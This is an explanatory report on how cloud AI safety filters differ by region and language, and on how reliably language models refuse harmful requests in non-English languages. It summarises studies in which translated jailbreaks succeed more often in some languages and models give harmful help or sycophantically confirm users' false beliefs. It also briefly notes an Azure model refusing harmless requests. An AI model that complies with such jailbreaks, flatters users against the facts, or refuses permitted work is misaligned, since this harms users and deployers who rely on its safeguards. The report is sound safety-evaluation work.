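Model Armor does not run in any region in South America, Africa or the Middle East, according to Google Cloud, though some screening can still happen from other regions. Google runs servers that let AI agents use its tools, and some of these send text across borders to Model Armor when it isn't available nearby. Other servers follow data residency rules, and Google describes screening for those only within the EU and the United States. Agents that use these servers elsewhere therefore seem to go without Model Armor screening.

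### Microsoft's regional features

Microsoft Foundry is available in 30 ordinary Azure regions, including Brazil South and South Africa North. This gives customers in South America and Africa a local option that Amazon's tiers and Google's Model Armor lack. However, Microsoft warns that features may vary by region, so a region with Foundry may not have every safety feature. Microsoft directs customers to separate pages for each service because no single table covers every combination of model and feature.

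Content Safety's jailbreak filter, Prompt Shields, also looks for malicious instructions hidden in documents. The service also offers protected-material filters and groundedness detection, which checks answers against source material much like Amazon's grounding check. Microsoft says some Content Safety features are available only in certain regions, so a customer in Brazil or South Africa has to check whether each of these is available there.

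These restrictions probably matter most to deployers who add Content Safety themselves, for instance because they call a serverless model through an API that has no default filter. If a feature is missing from their region, Microsoft advises creating the resource in a region that supports it. The filter then works, but these deployers, like Amazon's and Google's customers, have to send their text to another region.

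Where the model itself runs depends on the deployment type. By default, Microsoft processes text within the customer's chosen geography. A "DataZone" deployment may use any data centre in a wider area, such as the United States or the EU, and a "Global" one may use any geography where the model runs. In describing these types, Microsoft mentions no difference in filtering. For every type, the data Microsoft stores for abuse monitoring stays in the customer's geography, unlike the data Amazon stores after cross-Region inference.

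Customers sometimes suspect regional differences that the documentation doesn't mention. In April, Mujtaba (2026) complained in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* that a model on Azure was refusing harmless requests, such as booking medical appointments. Moving the deployment from one US region to another reportedly fixed the problem. Nobody established the cause, and one customer's experience is very weak evidence that the safeguards differed.

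### Human review in Europe and government clouds

Besides filters, the cloud region can change who may read a customer's data. Microsoft's abuse monitoring on Azure starts with automated checks for signs of misuse, and people may then read some of the flagged prompts and answers. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Microsoft uses human reviewers located there.

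Microsoft lets some customers apply to turn off human review and the data storage it depends on. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Microsoft must approve each customer for this exemption, so two companies in the same region can have different levels of monitoring.

Protection differs more in Azure Government, a separate cloud for US government bodies and their partners. As of July 2025, Microsoft kept content filters on by default there but didn't enable all of its abuse monitoring, and it made customers responsible for detecting and limiting misuse. None of the Azure OpenAI features available there stored customer data, so Microsoft presumably couldn't do its usual human review, which relies on stored prompts.

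This arrangement makes sense because a government agency may not want a company's employees reading sensitive material, and it probably has its own security staff. But the agency then has to detect misuse by its own people, with less outside scrutiny than an ordinary company gets. If its internal oversight is weak, it could miss a pattern that Microsoft's reviewers would have caught.

Government clouds also tend to get new services later, and the documentation can be out of date. Microsoft's regional support page listed AI agents as unsupported in Azure Government, but *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced in September that agents and three GPT-5.6 models were available there. The announcement doesn't mention abuse monitoring, so the 2025 arrangement for it may have changed.

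Amazon's government cloud, GovCloud, has two regions, and guardrail checks from either region stay within those two. Only the western region is on the list of regions with safeguard tiers, although the eastern region is on the list of routes as a source. An agency planning to use the eastern region should test whether the Standard tier works there. Neither region has the Standard grounding check.

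A sovereign cloud aims to keep operation and control, as well as data, within a territory. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud became generally available on 15 January 2026, according to CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch*. AWS promises in its *Design approach* that this cloud will have no critical dependencies on infrastructure outside the EU. Sending text to Amazon's ordinary European regions for filtering might satisfy that promise, but it would undercut the purpose of a separate cloud. Amazon would probably have to install the filters inside the sovereign cloud to offer the Standard tier there.

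The published tier list doesn't include the sovereign cloud. Amazon's guide to that cloud refers customers to a page on regional features, but AWS has since moved that page's contents to individual model pages. A public body choosing between Amazon's clouds therefore has to look up the safeguards model by model.

Isolated systems can still filter content. Microsoft sells text and image filters in "disconnected containers", software packages that customers can run without a connection to Azure. The largest risk may be that newer or more demanding filters are missing, because a host has less reason to rebuild them for a small, isolated group of customers.

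## Which languages the safety filters cover

A filter may fail because of the language a user writes in, even if it runs in the right region. Most filters score how likely a message is to be harmful and block it if the score passes a threshold. Developers train them on examples labelled safe or harmful. Most of these examples are in English, so developers who want a multilingual filter often machine-translate them.

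### How filters fail in other languages

Translated examples are cheap to produce, and training on them is probably much better than training on English alone. But Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that machine translation is poor for low-resource languages and that translated examples leave out harms specific to a place. One of their tests used a request for a post insisting that a sky lantern festival doesn't disturb flights. Meta's open-weight filter Llama Guard 3 rated the request safe, but Thai annotators considered it harmful. The request was written in English, so the error seems to come from the filter's lack of knowledge about Thailand rather than from difficulty with the Thai language.

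A filter can also flag harmless text because of the script it is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the harm score. This might happen if most of the Arabic text in a training set is harmful, because the script then predicts the harmful label.

Using one threshold for every language can lead a filter to flag more harmless text in one language and miss more hate speech in another. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. Its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, with a threshold of 0.5 for both. It wrongly flagged 42% of the French sentences and 58% of the Portuguese ones, but missed 54% of implicit hate in French and only 25% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could reduce these differences,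 but here they would mostly trade one error for the other, because in every language the classifier was only slightly better than chance at scoring hateful sentences above harmless ones.

### What Amazon and Microsoft list

AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* has a separate list for each filter. Amazon has both tuned and tested its filters for languages marked "optimized and supported", but has only tested them for languages marked "supported". Microsoft makes a similar distinction. The lists for the two companies compare as follows, with Amazon's as of June 2026:

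| Filter | Tuned or specially trained | Listed without this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, harmful content and jailbreaks, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | None |
| Amazon, harmful content and jailbreaks, Standard tier | 17 languages | 67 more entries |
| Amazon, denied topics, Standard tier | The same 17 | 83 more entries |
| Amazon, personal information | The same 17 | None |
| Amazon, blocked words | None | English, French, Spanish |
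| Amazon, grounding check | English, French, Spanish | None |
| Microsoft, harmful content and jailbreaks | 8 languages | About 100 more entries |
| Microsoft, groundedness, protected material and standard custom categories | English | None |

Amazon's coverage has grown quickly. Its filters gained French and Spanish only in December 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024), and the Standard tier launched six months later with support for up to 60 languages. Some entries on the current language list are the same language in a different script.

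Amazon warns that guardrails are "ineffective with languages that aren't supported". It supports Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Zulu for denied topics (subjects the customer chooses to ban, such as investment advice), but not for filtering harmful content and jailbreaks. A retailer could therefore stop its assistant from discussing a banned subject in Hausa, but couldn't rely on Amazon's filter to catch hate speech or a jailbreak in that language.

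Coverage also depends on script. Hindi is one of the 17 tuned languages, but Hindi written in Latin letters, as many people type it online, is only on the denied-topics list.

Microsoft's *content filter severity levels* lists the eight languages used to train and test its harm filters: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Microsoft warns that accuracy and false positive rates may vary in other languages. Its longer language table marks Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Zulu as supported but not specially trained. It also marks "Unknown language" as supported, so "supported" may mean little more than that the service accepts the text.

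When Microsoft launched the text filter, it said the model was trained on more than 100 languages but designed to support the same eight. A company could truthfully advertise either number. Perhaps the model learned many languages in general training but got safety training in only eight.

The English-only filters leave gaps even in widely spoken languages. Amazon's grounding check covers Spanish but Microsoft's does not, though both companies trained their harm filters for Spanish.

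### How well commercial filters work in Southeast Asia

The best comparison of commercial filters across languages comes from Tasawong and colleagues. They machine-translated 600 pairs of prompts and responses from English safety tests into seven Southeast Asian languages, and people fluent in English and the target language corrected the translations. Because every language has the same test items, differences between languages are fairly easy to interpret.

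The table gives F1 scores for some of the filters and, in brackets, the share of harmless prompts each one flagged. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Filter | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Model Armor | 61.7 (16.3%) | 59.5 (19.1%) | 50.3 (17.5%) | 35.9 (17.5%) |
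| Azure AI Content Safety | 57.5 (7.2%) | 36.1 (5.6%) | 41.4 (6.0%) | 21.2 (5.6%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.1 (5.2%) | 51.1 (4.8%) | 21.4 (0.8%) | 0.0 (0.0%) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.1 (12.0%) | 79.5 (11.6%) | 78.2 (11.2%) | 69.2 (10.8%) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 85.6 (33.9%) | 83.6 (35.9%) | 72.2 (32.3%) | 72.1 (51.0%) |

OpenAI's filter flagged no Burmese prompts, harmful or harmless, so its false alarm rate of zero is misleading on its own. Azure's filter had a slightly lower false alarm rate in Burmese than in English, so its lower F1 score in Burmese must come from missing more harmful prompts. PolyGuard, an open-weight filter, caught many more harmful prompts than Azure's did but also flagged about half of the harmless Burmese prompts.

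The three commercial services did poorly even in English, probably in part because general safety tests include harms that the services' categories don't cover. These results are a year old, and the companies may have improved their filters since.

A second set of prompts asked for content that breaks local taboos. The average score fell by about 36 points, whether the prompts were in English or in a local language. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because the measure used for this comparison drops automatically when fewer prompts are harmful, and many prompts in this set were only "sensitive", which counted as safe. Still, translating messages into English before filtering them probably wouldn't solve the problem, since the filters also struggled with the English versions.

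### African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. An AI model wrote prompts in English about situations in each country, and half of the prompts were harmful. Native speakers checked the machine translations. Each language had about 1,000 test prompts.

Nearly half of the specialised guard models scored an F1 of 53.1 or less at separating safe prompts from harmful ones, where random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models tended to flag harmless ones. Making every model stricter would therefore improve some and worsen others.

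General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds when classifying the same prompts. A deployer might therefore get better protection in Hausa by having a strong general model screen messages than by buying a dedicated filter, although an extra call to a large model costs more.

Local training data can also help a lot. Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter guard model on their own data, and it performed competitively with models up to 30 times larger. Its training and test prompts were created in much the same way, so it would probably do worse on real messages.

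### Two guard models with very different language counts

PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard covers 119, according to their developers. Both teams relied substantially on machine-translated English data. Sabadin and colleagues tested one version of PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard in 11 languages, all of which PolyGuard's training covered.

They used public test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. For each language, at least 418 sentences were harmless but looked like hate speech, for instance because they quoted abuse in order to condemn it. Another 138 to 145 sentences were hateful but contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the percentage of harmless sentences each filter flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful ones it missed:

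| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 41.3 / 15.0 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| German | 49.9 / 33.1 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Mandarin | 40.0 / 27.9 | 23.0 / 24.3 | 61.2 / 5.7 |
| Arabic | 43.4 / 49.7 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7 / 72.1 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The larger Qwen3Guard model missed less hate in English than the smaller one, but more in Arabic. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed far more hate in Arabic than in English. Arabic speakers could therefore be more likely than English speakers to have a harmless message blocked and to receive an abusive one.

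The larger Qwen3Guard covers seven times as many languages as PolyGuard, but it missed more hateful sentences in all eleven languages tested, while flagging fewer harmless ones. To compare the filters without depending on a threshold, Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each one scored hateful sentences above harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, both averaged 0.81 over nine languages, but only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script. Native speakers correctly classified about 86% of the Arabic sentences and 92% of the Hindi ones, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the filters' low scores.

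The harmless sentences were deliberately difficult, so the false alarm rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation. The filters were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers are affiliated with Tuteliq, a moderation company, so they have an interest in showing that existing filters are weak. But they didn't test Tuteliq's products, and they published their code and results for others to check.

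The rates of missed hate differ between languages by more than chance would explain. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap between Arabic and English was 55 percentage points, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst languages. The differences in false alarms for that model and PolyGuard were no larger than chance would produce, so this test gives little evidence that wrongful blocking varies by language.

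### Why a language count says little

The number of languages a filter covers does not show how well it works in each one. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages for its multilingual filter, but the filter missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi, compared with 4.6% in English. Better training data can help substantially. A version trained only on PolyGuard's data missed 1,531 harmful answers, while the multilingual filter missed 360.

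Even that filter wrongly flagged 1,482 harmless answers, about four times as many as the harmful ones it missed. Only 16.6% of the answers in the test were harmful, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produced many false alarms. The totals imply that the filter missed about 7.5% of harmful answers and flagged about 6% of harmless ones. If only one answer in 100 were harmful in real use, the filter would block about 93 harmful answers and 600 harmless ones out of every 10,000. A deployer could raise the threshold to reduce wrongful blocks, but the filter would then miss more harmful answers, and it already misses more than a fifth of them in Hindi.

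A filter can also work in more languages than its language count suggests. PolyGuard's 17 languages include only one of the seven Southeast Asian languages that Tasawong and colleagues tested, but its F1 score was 83.9 in Malay and 83.6 in both Thai and Indonesian, close to its English score. Training on one language may improve results in similar ones, though apparently this didn't help enough in Tamil and Burmese.

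Finally, a single entry may cover several varieties of a language. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that words can mean different things in different places, and that it's unclear how reliably filters carry over from one variety to another. The paper focuses on Taiwan, which uses traditional Chinese characters. Amazon has tuned its harm filter for simplified characters but only tested it for traditional ones. Amazon's entry for English covers all locales, but English dialects can be a problem too. Sabadin and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English.

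### An Amharic service on Amazon

Suppose a bank in Addis Ababa builds an assistant on Bedrock and turns on every text filter in a Standard guardrail. A customer who writes in English gets all of them. According to Amazon's lists, a customer who writes in Amharic gets this:

| Protection | Status in Amharic |
| --- | --- |
| Denied topics | Supported, but not tuned |
| Harmful content and jailbreaks | Not supported |
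| Personal information | Not supported |
| Blocked words | Not supported |
| Grounding check | Not supported |
| The model's own refusals | Still present, but may be less reliable |

The bank can still stop the assistant from giving investment advice in Amharic. The bank might also be able to define threats or hate speech as a denied topic, but it would have to test whether this works. It can't count on Amazon's filters to catch a jailbreak, hide a customer's personal details or detect an answer that contradicts the bank's documents.

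The bank might not notice the gap, because a low number of blocked messages in Amharic could mean either that customers rarely send harmful messages or that the filter can't detect them.

To add protection, the bank could translate each message into English and check the translation with ApplyGuardrail, but translation takes time and may lose the meaning that makes a message harmful. It could instead use Azure's harm filter, which accepts Amharic but was not specially trained on it. Results from *AfriGuard* suggest that a strong general-purpose model, or a small filter trained on Amharic examples, might work better than either option.

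## How well models refuse harmful requests outside English

When no filter works in a user's language, the model's own refusals may be the only protection left. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with harmful English prompts translated into other languages. It failed on 79% of the prompts in low-resource languages but on fewer than 15% in high-resource ones, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). Another early study found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages. These figures no longer describe current models. Newer tests mostly find smaller gaps, and some models now refuse less reliably in English than in other languages.

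### How far other languages lag behind English

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They published the results in January 2026 in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

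The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. An AI model graded the responses, and people who knew each language checked the grades. If a person disagreed with the model, the human grade counted. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm, so a model could pass without refusing.

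On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but every language scored within roughly 10 to 15% of English. The gap also affected languages with plenty of digital text, such as Japanese and Mandarin. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and, in most languages, strongest for intellectual property. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best language for one model and about 14% below it for the other.

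Results for individual languages varied more than these averages suggest:

| Language | Result |
| --- | --- |
| French | About 1 point from English on average, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks and 6 to 8 points better on private information |
| Japanese | Jailbreaks succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model and 33% against the other, compared with 26.3% and 23% in English |
| Korean | In 127 cases a jailbreak worked in only one of Korean and English; 98 of these worked only in Korean |
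| Mandarin | The two models responded acceptably to 65% and 67% of jailbreaks |
| Swahili | At least one model responded acceptably to only about half of jailbreaks; the two models differed by up to 31 points |
| Farsi | Of 496 responses, 21 were unacceptable where the English one was acceptable |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable responses were about as common as in English |
| Malay | Safeguards generally held less well than in English |
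| Telugu | Responses were inconsistent, and some were unintelligible |

The Farsi and Cantonese results look reassuring partly because the institutes didn't translate the jailbreak prompts into those languages. A fair comparison with Japanese or Korean would have to exclude jailbreak prompts from the Japanese or Korean results too.

Many of the failed answers began with a warning but then gave harmful help. Others gave poor advice. When a user asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised them in English to avoid direct contact and report it, but in Farsi to talk to the neighbour. The Farsi answer could put the user in danger, even though most people wouldn't think of it as a failed refusal.

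The Telugu annotator marked many responses as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. One of the models answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so someone who reads only Telugu might not understand a refusal.

These results are better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are today. The institutes did the work in the period up to February 2025, on models that were already far from the best available. They ran the tests once in each language, after checking in a few languages that repeated runs gave similar results. Several languages had only one annotator. Annotators could see which model had responded and how the AI grader had judged the response, which may have influenced them.

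### Models that fail most often in English

A much larger Stanford University study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026), found that the gap can run in the opposite direction. The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts that each exist in ten languages: English, Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Italian, Javanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. They tested 16 models from five families, most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million responses in total.

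OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the responses. A refusal that leaked useful details counted as unsafe. Two human evaluators reviewed a sample of 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe ratings 93% and 97% of the time.

The failure rates below are averages over all ten languages. Each range runs from the safest configuration in the family to the least safe:

| Family | Models tested | Failure rate |
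| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku and Haiku 4.5 | 2.3–4.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-chat | 2.9–3.0% |
| GPT | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 4.2–6.6% |
| Gemini | Six Flash and Flash-Lite models | 3.5–11.8% |
| Grok | Four fast models, two with reasoning and two without | 5.3–28.1% |

The choice of model mattered more than the randomness setting, which changed a given model's failure rate by at most 2.5 points. Most of the models were small or fast versions, so these figures may not hold for the same companies' strongest models.

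GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier research would predict. But English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many configurations are the same model at different settings. At the standard setting, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models.

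The reversal was largest for Grok, which failed on 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Reasoning before answering lowered both rates and narrowed the gap. Grok models with reasoning failed on 10.0% of requests in English and 6.8% in Bengali, while those without it failed on 35.4% and 18.8%. English also had the highest failure rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all the models, largely because of Grok.

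Grok failed more often in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali, and trouble understanding those languages seems to explain little of the difference. A confused answer is rarely dangerous, so incomprehension could have made Grok look safer in them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of incomprehension in Grok's responses. It found them in about 4% of the Javanese responses and in fewer of the Swahili and Bengali ones. Removing those responses changed the failure rates by less than one point, and English remained at least six points worse than each of the other three languages. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that were least safe in English. Typically, the English answer gave detailed help, while the answer in a low-resource language was a short refusal.

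The cause of the reversal is still unknown. The prompts may work best in English because English speakers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because they found a similar reversal with XSafety, another set of prompts, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. However, XSafety also relies on translation, so this result doesn't completely rule out the explanation. With XSafety, the reversal affected eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than with the original prompts, so it evidently depends on the prompts as well as the model.

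### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A failure rate doesn't show whether a model is generally unsafe, a prompt is difficult or a language causes trouble. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. The probability of a safe response is

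P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The terms are:

- θ is how safe the model is in general.
- δ is how much safer or less safe this particular model is in the language than its general level would suggest.
- β is how difficult the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much difficulty the language adds for every prompt and every model.
- τ is any further difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
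- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If the model's ability (θ + δ) equals the difficulty (β + γ + τ), the probability of a safe response is 50%.

For example, suppose α = 2, θ = 1 and β = 0. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. Suppose another language makes prompts generally harder (γ = 0.3) and this model is also a little weak in it (δ = −0.2). The probability falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this prompt is also unusually difficult in that language (τ = 1), the probability falls to σ(−1), or 27%. Each problem needs a different fix. More training in the language might help with δ, while a high τ could mean the prompt has a bad translation.

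γ is hard to separate from τ because a language that is difficult overall looks much like one in which many individual prompts are difficult. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 prompts whose relative difficulty changed little between languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless the data clearly showed otherwise. In simulations with a realistic mix of prompts, between 2.5% and 27% of the 40 chosen prompts were unsuitable. If half of all prompts became harder, the method did worse than choosing prompts at random. The estimates of τ are therefore less certain than the failure rates.

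The formula predicted responses well. Given a random safe response and a random unsafe one, it assigned the higher probability of safety to the safe one about 94% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for a language left out of the fitting. A prediction based only on a request's language was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Across these models as a group, whether a request succeeds depends much more on the model and the request than on the language, partly because some models do worse in English and others do better.

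The same analysis suggests that how readily a model refuses is mostly a single trait. Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others too, so it makes sense to give each model one value of θ. The evidence for a single trait was strong on MultiJail but borderline on XSafety.

### Errors in the translated prompts

Bad translations could make models look more or less safe than they are. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and found that 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems. About 11% were therefore flawed, although the dataset's creators had described it as natively translated.

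Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it can't account for most of the differences between languages, though it probably explains some of the most extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues found six serious mistranslations among the 50 largest values of τ, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs became one about selling medicine, and a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up.

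GPT-5.2 judged 57% of the responses to the Bengali version of the car question unsafe, although warming up a car is harmless. The models may have inferred the intended question, or GPT-5.2 may have inferred it when judging the responses.

Zhang and colleagues found that the most extreme gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons, rather than abstract ones, such as discrimination. Theft had the highest average τ among the 100 largest gaps, at 4.0, but the car question accounts for at least eight of those gaps, each in a different language. Without those eight, theft would average about 2.1, slightly below discrimination at 2.2. Weapons would still be higher, at 2.7, so the pattern may be real but is probably weaker than it first appears.

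Even a good translation can change how a request comes across. The native speakers looked at 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One asked for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. In other cases, the request seemed less threatening in the new language. The sample is small, so it shows only that culture may contribute.

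Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages. A model that always refused a prompt in English might refuse it only sometimes in Javanese or Swahili. A single run, as in the joint government test, is therefore less reliable in these languages, where researchers most need good data.

### Agreeing with users

Models can also cause harm through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes regardless of the facts. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested for it in 38 languages on six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Their 33 topics ranged from entertainment to illegal activities and substance use.

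For each prompt, Shah and colleagues prepared one reply that agreed with the user and another that disagreed or refused. They then calculated how likely the model was to produce each reply, averaging over the pieces of text in it so that longer replies weren't penalised. If the agreeing reply was more likely, they counted the result as sycophantic. Because the models didn't write any replies themselves, the researchers didn't have to judge garbled answers in languages that a model writes badly.

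The table gives the share of cases in which each model preferred to agree. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
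| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and text processing designed for particular language groups, including Indian languages in Sarvam-M's case. The advantage disappeared in languages the models hadn't been prepared for.

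Safety-critical topics had no extra protection against sycophancy in languages nearly absent from training. Mistral's sycophancy rate was higher in these languages than in high-resource ones, by 28.8 points on safety-critical topics and 29.0 points on neutral ones. Sarvam-M's was higher by 40.9 points on safety-critical topics and 34.6 points on neutral ones.

These figures may overstate how strongly the models favor agreement. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would pick the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the rates in the last column are near 50%. Much of the rise could therefore come from the models understanding less. That can't explain every result, because several models agreed more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though differences in the wording of the translated replies might account for some of this.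 Whatever the cause, the models gave speakers of these languages little protection from having a false or harmful belief confirmed.

Results could also differ in real conversations, where a model may refuse at first and then comply when the user insists. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, or any models larger than 24 billion parameters.

### What developers report about newer models

System cards cover newer models but often give little detail on individual languages. Google tests whether its Gemini models break its safety policies in several languages, and its cards give the change from the previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), published in September, reports a multilingual result 5.4 points worse than Gemini 3.7 Flash's. The new model was 0.4 points better on the general text safety test, so a developer who looked only at that test could reasonably have concluded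 that the upgrade was slightly safer.

Google described the multilingual change as a slight regression. Its staff reviewed the losses by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly either false positives, where the automated grader was wrong, or not egregious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a response that isn't egregious may still break Google's rules, and the card doesn't include the number of losses of each kind.

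It also gives no failure rate for any language, so the 5.4-point rise could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 20% to 25.4%. The rise could be spread evenly over many languages or come mostly from a few.

An earlier card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, reports a change in the other direction, with a multilingual result 5.45 points better than that of Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two changes don't simply cancel out, because Gemini 3.7 came in between and Google sometimes revises its tests. But they suggest that protection outside English can shift noticeably between versions released within months of each other. Gemini 3.8 Flash is no longer Google's newest model, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October.

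Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of harmful requests, child safety and users' wellbeing. An overall comparison like this could hide a decline in one language and an improvement in another. Similarly, if Anthropic's seven test languages are weighted equally, an average failure rate of 5% could mean 5% in every language, or 3% in six and 17% in the seventh.

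### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which models researchers tested. A study of only GPT models would probably find low-resource languages the most dangerous, while a study of only Grok would find English the most dangerous. None of the studies by Vij, Zhang, Shah and their colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026.

The prompts matter just as much, and some aren't harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English prompts as benign or mostly harmless. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Refusing to answer it would be over-refusal but would count as a safe response. A model that refuses too much in one language could therefore seem safer in that language.

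Whether a request is harmful can also depend on the country. In the joint test, a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to check whether models respect copyright. The Cantonese annotator, applying Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired.

Translated prompts, like translated training data for filters, can also miss local harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include questions about such products. Neither the joint test nor MultiJail includes Hausa, and Swahili is the only sub-Saharan African language in either.

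The choice of grader can affect the measured failure rate as much as the language does. In one set of Japanese responses from the joint test, with 400 from each model, the AI grader found 41 unacceptable for one model (about 10%) and 11 for the other (about 3%). Human annotators found 81 (about 20%) and 30 (7.5%). The AI grader often accepted harmful answers because they came with a warning. Overall, it disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These figures seem to include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal, which matter less for safety.

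A grader may also treat languages differently. One model wrote a ballad in English and Farsi about a gunslinger who defends a town with illegal ammunition. The grader accepted the English version, whose hero had a Western name, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons.

Zhang and colleagues found smaller effects when they changed graders. When they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader instead of GPT-5.2, the failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and that of the least safe Grok configuration rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. The order of the models stayed the same. Rankings may be fairly robust even when the exact rates aren't, at least if the models' failure rates are far apart.

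Finally, researchers may test either a model on its own or a finished product. Shah and colleagues measured preferences inside the model, which users never see directly. When Zhang and colleagues corrected Grok's failure rates for incomprehension, they also left out requests that the API had blocked. Excluding those requests makes sense for studying the model, but a block protects users as much as a refusal does.

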